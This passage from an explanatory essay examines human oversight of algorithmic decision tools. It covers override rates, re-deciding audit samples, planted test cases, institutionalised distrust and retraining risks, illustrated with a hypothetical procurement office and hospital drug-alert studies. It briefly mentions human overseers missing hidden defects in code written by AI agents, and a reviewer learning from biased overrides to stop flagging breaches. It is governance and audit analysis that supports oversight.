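Ben Green thinks laws of this kind can do harm. In his 2022 article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight expected of them, and that the policies also legitimise flawed tools. An agency can defend a bad algorithm by pointing to the official who checks its output, and can blame that official when something goes wrong.

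Green would require an agency, before it adopts a tool, to show that using an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case and reject it through a democratic process.

The GDPR's structure makes the objection stronger. The CJEU lists safeguards that must accompany an automated decision authorised by national law, including sound statistical procedures and measures to minimise errors. If a person makes the decision, Article 22 doesn't apply, although general data-protection duties such as accuracy remain. An organisation therefore has a reason to add just enough human involvement to avoid Article 22. If that involvement is real but poor, the affected person loses the safeguards and gains little in return. The DHS inventory shows the same incentive under the US memorandum.

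Human oversight can be effective. In the Colorado trial, teams that could see a risk score and were free to ignore it seem to have protected children better than teams without the score. But they were trained teams using a tool that researchers had tested in that setting, so the result also supports Green's demand for evidence.

Defenders of the AI Act can say that it doesn't rely on oversight alone. It also requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and a recruiter's presence doesn't excuse them from either. From December 2027, these requirements answer much of the objection for systems in Annex III, but they don't answer it for a procurement reviewer.

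Another reply is that dropping the human requirement wouldn't get rid of the bad tools. Agencies might run them without anyone checking, as Uber did with its suspensions. Green doesn't propose that, but it could easily happen if a legislature accepted the criticism and ignored the remedy.

The remedy could also delay useful tools, and a full public review would be excessive for a program that looks up suppliers in a register. Such a review seems well justified for a reviewer that makes contested judgements about people or large sums of money. The Veterans Affairs tool would have had trouble passing, since anyone who tried it on a few dozen contracts would have seen it value some of them at $34 million. If a rule required only human review, the department could say it had complied because it had some human review.

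## Checking that human authority is real

An office can have some human review without anyone really deciding. It will probably cite its override rate as proof that its officials do decide, because the software already counts overrides. The rate can point to problems, but no rate, high or low, proves that officials override the right flags.

### What an override rate can show

In the hypothetical procurement office, 190 of the month's 280 flags are wrong, so an official who judged every flag correctly would override 68% of them. Another official could reach the same rate by overriding flags at random, without opening a file. The table uses the earlier costs of 50,000 for passing a breach and 10,000 for stopping a sound contract.

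| Each month | Perfect official | Random official |
|---|---|---|
| Flags overridden | 190 | 190 |
| Flagged breaches let through | 0 | 61 |
| Sound contracts stopped | 0 | 61 |
| Cost of errors | 0 | 3.66 million |

The random official does almost twice as much damage as letting every flag stand, which would cost 1.9 million.

If the office knows how many flags are wrong, it can calculate the fewest errors its officials could have made, which is the difference between the number of wrong flags and the number of overrides. In the earlier example, officials override 132 flags when 190 are wrong, so they must make at least 58 errors. They actually make 94, by accepting 76 wrong flags and overriding 18 right ones. In the table, the two numbers match, so the officials could have made anywhere from 0 to 180 errors.

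An override rate near zero or 100% is a reason to check some of the case files. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for human control of AI in software security, compares the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. It concludes that an operator who never overrides a fallible machine is not reviewing. That conclusion is fair only if the operator has seen enough cases. If 2% of the flags from a register lookup are wrong, an official who gets 30 of them has about a 55% chance of having none to override.

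A very high rate can also be appropriate, as it apparently was for ALICE's alerts at Brazil's Ministry of Defence. The European Union's data protection supervisor, the EDPS, cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish algorithm that assesses domestic violence risk. Police followed the algorithm's recommendations in 95% of cases, which could mean that it was accurate or that officers didn't question it.

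Hospital studies show that the override rate reveals little about judgement. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of drug alerts. Clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts, and between 29% and 100% of the overrides were appropriate. In one intensive-care study, staff overrode about 82% of dose alerts and about 87% of drug-interaction alerts. In that study, 85% of the dose-alert overrides were appropriate, but none of the interaction-alert overrides were.

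Overall accuracy can mislead too. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) examined 382 alerts in a Seoul emergency department and judged 92.4% of the physicians' responses appropriate. But only 28 of the alerts were clinically relevant, and physicians overrode 15 of those. A physician who overrode all 382 alerts would have responded appropriately 92.7% of the time. Park and colleagues picked types of alert that physicians often overrode, so these figures don't describe the hospital's alerts in general.

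An office therefore needs to know what share of wrong flags and what share of correct flags its officials override, but the override log contains neither figure.

### Deciding a sample of cases again

To estimate those shares, an auditor has to decide a random sample of cases again. The sample should mix overrides, acceptances and proposals that raised no flag. Someone else first removes the flag, the official's decision and the reasons from each file. The auditor reads the contract and the rule, records a verdict, and only then sees what the official did. The auditor should also note what information the official had, since a reasonable decision can turn out wrong when a document arrives later.

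Checking only the overrides would lead the hypothetical office to overestimate how often its decisions are right. The auditor would expect to find about seven mistakes in a random sample of 50 overrides, but about 26 in a sample of 50 acceptances. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of acceptances for rubber-stamping.

The missing figures can be estimated from the two samples together. Officials were mistaken in 7 of the 50 sampled overrides and 26 of the 50 sampled acceptances, which suggests about 18 mistakes among all 132 overrides and about 77 among all 148 acceptances. The officials therefore override roughly 60% of wrong flags and 20% of right ones. These estimates have wide margins, and the override sample is compatible with anything from about 9 to 35 mistaken overrides a month.

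The auditor should also check that the log matches what happened. In the Seoul study, the log recorded 200 overrides and 182 accepted alerts, but the patients' files showed 355 overrides. Many physicians had dropped a prescription after an alert, then reordered it within 48 hours. A buyer could similarly withdraw the flagged laptop contract and resubmit it under a new number.

Auditors make mistakes too, so two of them should judge some of the same files separately. Kappa measures their agreement beyond chance, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Park and colleagues' reviewers reached only 0.47 on whether an alert was relevant and 0.28 on whether the physician responded appropriately. The studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed reported values between 0.79 and 0.97. If two auditors often disagree about the same rule, the audit can't show whether officials applied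 it correctly, and the rule is probably too vague.

An auditor who knows an official's reputation may judge that official's decisions more harshly. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, a study of alerts about drugs that can damage the kidneys, drew 200 of its 300 sampled overrides from prescribers who overrode often. The reviewers knew they might be looking at frequent overriders but did not know any individual's rate. Taking extra cases from frequent overriders finds problems faster, but an office that does this must give those cases less weight when it calculates an overall average.

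### What a clean sample can rule out

A sample with no errors is less reassuring than it seems. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random cases are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Cases checked, all clean | Error rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
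| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |

The top row matters for judging individuals. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of drug-interaction alerts in primary care, checked eight random overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates. The combined sample was large enough to estimate that 68.2% of the group's overrides were appropriate. But a prescriber whose eight sampled overrides were all appropriate could still be wrong in nearly a third of all their overrides.

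Missed breaches are the hardest errors to find. In the hypothetical office, 10 of the 1,720 unflagged contracts contain one. A random sample of 50 would include none of those ten about 74% of the time, and after such a result it would still be plausible that 6% of unflagged contracts contained breaches. That would mean about 100 missed breaches a month, more than the 90 breaches the reviewer flags. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the office would need to check about 445 contracts. At 20 minutes each, this would take 148 hours, compared with 93 hours to review all the flags.

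Few offices will pay for that every month. Checking 50 unflagged contracts a month for a year gives about a 97% chance of finding at least one missed breach, but the fault may do harm in the meantime. The office can also check places where breaches are likely, such as orders just below a spending limit or large contracts with one bidder. It should keep those results separate from the random sample's, because they can't show how common missed breaches are overall.

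An easier check is to run the reviewer on old contracts that contain known breaches. If it misses 10 out of 100, its true miss rate for contracts like those is probably between 6% and 17%. But this test covers only the kinds of breach that somebody has already found.

The EDPS warns that sampling can also miss errors that affect a particular group. If five of the 50 sampled contracts come from sole traders and none of the five contains an error, the error rate for sole traders could still plausibly be as high as 45%. The EDPS recommends using representative samples, checking more often where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, and being open about the method. It adds that sampling usually happens after the decision, when the harm may already have occurred. An audit therefore can't replace the official's own review of each flag.

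### Test cases, comparisons and review times

Planted cases keep officials alert, and because the office already knows the right answer, it doesn't need a long search for a rare error. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft from the Dutch data protection authority, suggests regular "mystery shopping", in which an organisation introduces misleading data or outputs and checks whether staff notice. It also suggests having staff make some decisions without the algorithm and mixing in random cases that the algorithm did not select. The authority published its final guidelines in July 2025, after the consultation, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025).

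*Builder, Defender, Breaker* pairs examples that have known flaws with matching examples that have none. The procurement office could similarly give each official ten wrong flags and ten right ones over a year, and score the two kinds separately. An official who judges all ten flags of one kind correctly could still plausibly have an error rate of 26% on that kind, so the results are more useful for finding a weakness that several officials share than for ranking them.

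Comparing officials works best when the office assigns flags at random, much as the court's rota assigned defendants to judges in the bail study. Suppose one official overrides 30 of 100 flags and another overrides 70 of 100 similar ones. About the same number of flags should be wrong in each set, so the two officials together must make at least about 40 errors. The comparison doesn't show who makes more of them, so an auditor has to decide some of the cases again. If each official handles 70 flags a month, a difference of up to about 17 percentage points between their override rates for one month could easily be due to chance.

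Review times help the auditor choose which files to open. If an official accepted 40 price flags in under a minute each, and every flag linked to five past purchases, the official probably didn't read the purchase records. But a minute is enough to look up a supplier in a register.

A long review is weak evidence of effective oversight. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing AI agents that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. An activity log would have recorded their work without showing that this evidence was missing. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied a lot.

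For each sampled decision, the auditor should compare the official's reason with the file. In Poly and colleagues' review, the most common reasons for overriding drug alerts were "will monitor" and the patient's previous tolerance of the drug. The auditor can confirm earlier use from the patient's records right away, but must check later whether the monitoring took place. If a procurement official wrote "urgent order", the auditor should look for the form and check whether it is dated before the override.

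### Objections to testing and timing staff

Planting test cases deceives employees who are acting in good faith. The office can reduce the deception by announcing that it uses test cases, without identifying them, and by telling officials the answer as soon as they decide. The deception that remains seems acceptable as a way to find out whether the check works. An official may still dismiss a strange but genuine file as a test, so the office should tell staff to treat every file as real.

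A more serious objection is that monitoring can damage the authority the audit is meant to protect. The Dutch draft warns that monitoring can make staff less willing to question an algorithm. It cites the Polish jobcentres, where a trainer told advisers not to correct profiles because "the Ministry will check it".

If the auditor checks acceptances as closely as overrides, agreeing with the flag is no longer the safer choice. The office can also publish what it measures, report most results by rule instead of by person, and keep review times out of appraisals. Results shouldn't be completely anonymous, because the office has to be able to act if one official approves everything unread. The ICO's *Human review*, part of the UK regulator's audit toolkit, says organisations should be able to review decisions again if there is "one rogue human reviewer". As a compromise, the auditor could reasonably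 hold the names and release one only when re-decided cases, rather than review times, show a serious pattern.

Officials can also game the measures. They can leave a file open over lunch, warn colleagues about a planted case, or override at random until they reach 68%. The office should therefore set no target for override rates or review times. It can detect some gaming by comparing how well officials do on planted cases and on the random sample. If they do much better on the planted cases, they have probably learned to recognise them, or the planted cases are too easy.

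Planted cases are most useful for questions with definite answers, such as whether an approval is missing. If the question is whether an order was urgent, the "right" answer may just be the opinion of whoever planted the case.

### Outside audits and institutionalised distrust

An office that audits itself has an interest in a favorable result. The EDPS recommends regular external audits that look at the people as well as the software. The audits should examine how far staff depend on the system's outputs, whether staff would do better to form their own view first, and whether they have enough time and information to intervene. Auditors should also check whether training and culture encourage people to challenge the system.

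The EDPS also describes institutionalised distrust, a broader approach that Laux proposed in 2023. The idea comes from democratic theory. Democracies earn trust partly by assuming that people in power may be incompetent, biased or self-interested, and by building in safeguards such as courts and open records. Laux applies this to the people who oversee algorithms and offers six principles. The table suggests how the procurement office might use them.

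| Principle | Possible use in the procurement office |
|---|---|
| Justification | The office publishes why it needs the reviewer and what results it expects |
| Periodic mandates | Auditors serve fixed terms |
| Collective decisions | Several people decide whether the audit results are acceptable |
| Limited powers | The team that runs the reviewer doesn't choose the audit sample |
| Legal accountability | Suppliers can challenge failures of oversight in court |
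| Transparency | The office publishes its test results and discloses any use of AI in the audit itself |

This approach addresses a weakness in Green's proposal to require evidence before adoption, since human oversight can deteriorate after a good initial test. It also spreads scrutiny evenly, because the sample can include any official's decisions, not only those of officials under suspicion.

The principles can conflict. An auditor who leaves after two years takes with them knowledge of how the reviewer fails, so terms should overlap. A study cited by the EDPS also suggests that institutionalised distrust may not work where an organisation's own norms are biased. If everyone in the office assumes that small suppliers are unreliable, a panel of colleagues will probably approve the same bad flags. Outside auditors and challenges from suppliers are more likely to expose the problem. Laux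 accepts that the principles don't guarantee a safe system and calls them a general scaffolding for local arrangements.

### Acting on what the audit finds

The office should set a maximum acceptable error rate before it sees the audit results. The ICO toolkit calls for a written test plan that gives the sampling method and size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance, and for the results to go to senior management. Without a limit set in advance, managers can easily decide that whatever the audit found was good enough.

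The numbers alone won't show what to fix. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight, and that organisations should combine such figures with reviews of individual cases. Those reviews can show whether a fault lies in the rule or the AI reviewer, or in the human check.

| What the audit finds | What the office might change |
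|---|---|
| One price test repeatedly compares different laptop models | Correct the test and recheck earlier flags that relied on it |
| Auditors can't agree on what breaks a rule | Ask the body that owns the rule to clarify it, and reduce the flag's force until then |
| Wrong flags rise across many rules after a software update | Return to the earlier version or withdraw the reviewer |
| Officials override right flags because they misunderstand an exception | Retrain them on those cases and show the exception in the flag |
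| Officials accept wrong flags they had no time to read | Provide more time or switch off the worst tests |
| Nearly all of a test's flags are right and its breaches are serious | Consider changing a note to a hold |

Withdrawing a reviewer is easier if the office has planned for it. The ICO suggests having a fallback and agreeing how long to use it while developers fix the fault. For the procurement office, this could mean checking the largest contracts by hand for two weeks. An office without a plan may keep using a reviewer it knows is faulty.

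Retuning the reviewer to produce fewer wrong flags usually makes it miss more breaches. Suppose a higher threshold halves the wrong flags from 190 to 95 but doubles the missed breaches from 10 to 20, while officials still override 60% of wrong flags and 20% of right ones. The total cost of errors rises slightly, from 2.16 million to 2.18 million a month, because the extra missed breaches add 500,000 while the cost of errors on flagged contracts falls from 1.66 million to 1.18 million. The change also saves 35 hours of review, so it may still be worthwhile, but an office that never checks unflagged contracts can't tell, because it sees only the lower cost on flagged ones.

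In the hypothetical office, about a third of the reviewer's training labels would be false if it learned from human decisions by treating each override as proof that the flag was wrong and each acceptance as proof that it was right. More than half of the "confirmed breaches" would be sound contracts.

Consistent errors are particularly harmful. If officials always override flags on contracts that senior managers propose, the reviewer may learn to stop flagging them. The override rate would then fall, and the office might think the reviewer had improved while breaches passed unexamined. A buyer who was good at persuading officials could likewise teach the reviewer to ignore a particular kind of breach. Putting past overrides into a language model's instructions as examples carries the same risk, even without retraining.

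The ICO toolkit warns that reviewers' inappropriate actions can corrupt an AI system in this way. It is safer for the system to learn from cases that auditors have decided again, including acceptances and unflagged contracts. The office should keep some of these cases out of training and use them to test the new version. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* says an accountable person should decide whether to retrain or replace a model, and it also calls for an independent test of security systems that learn from new data. Before approving a new version in the procurement office, that person should see how many breaches it misses, as well as how many fewer flags it raises.
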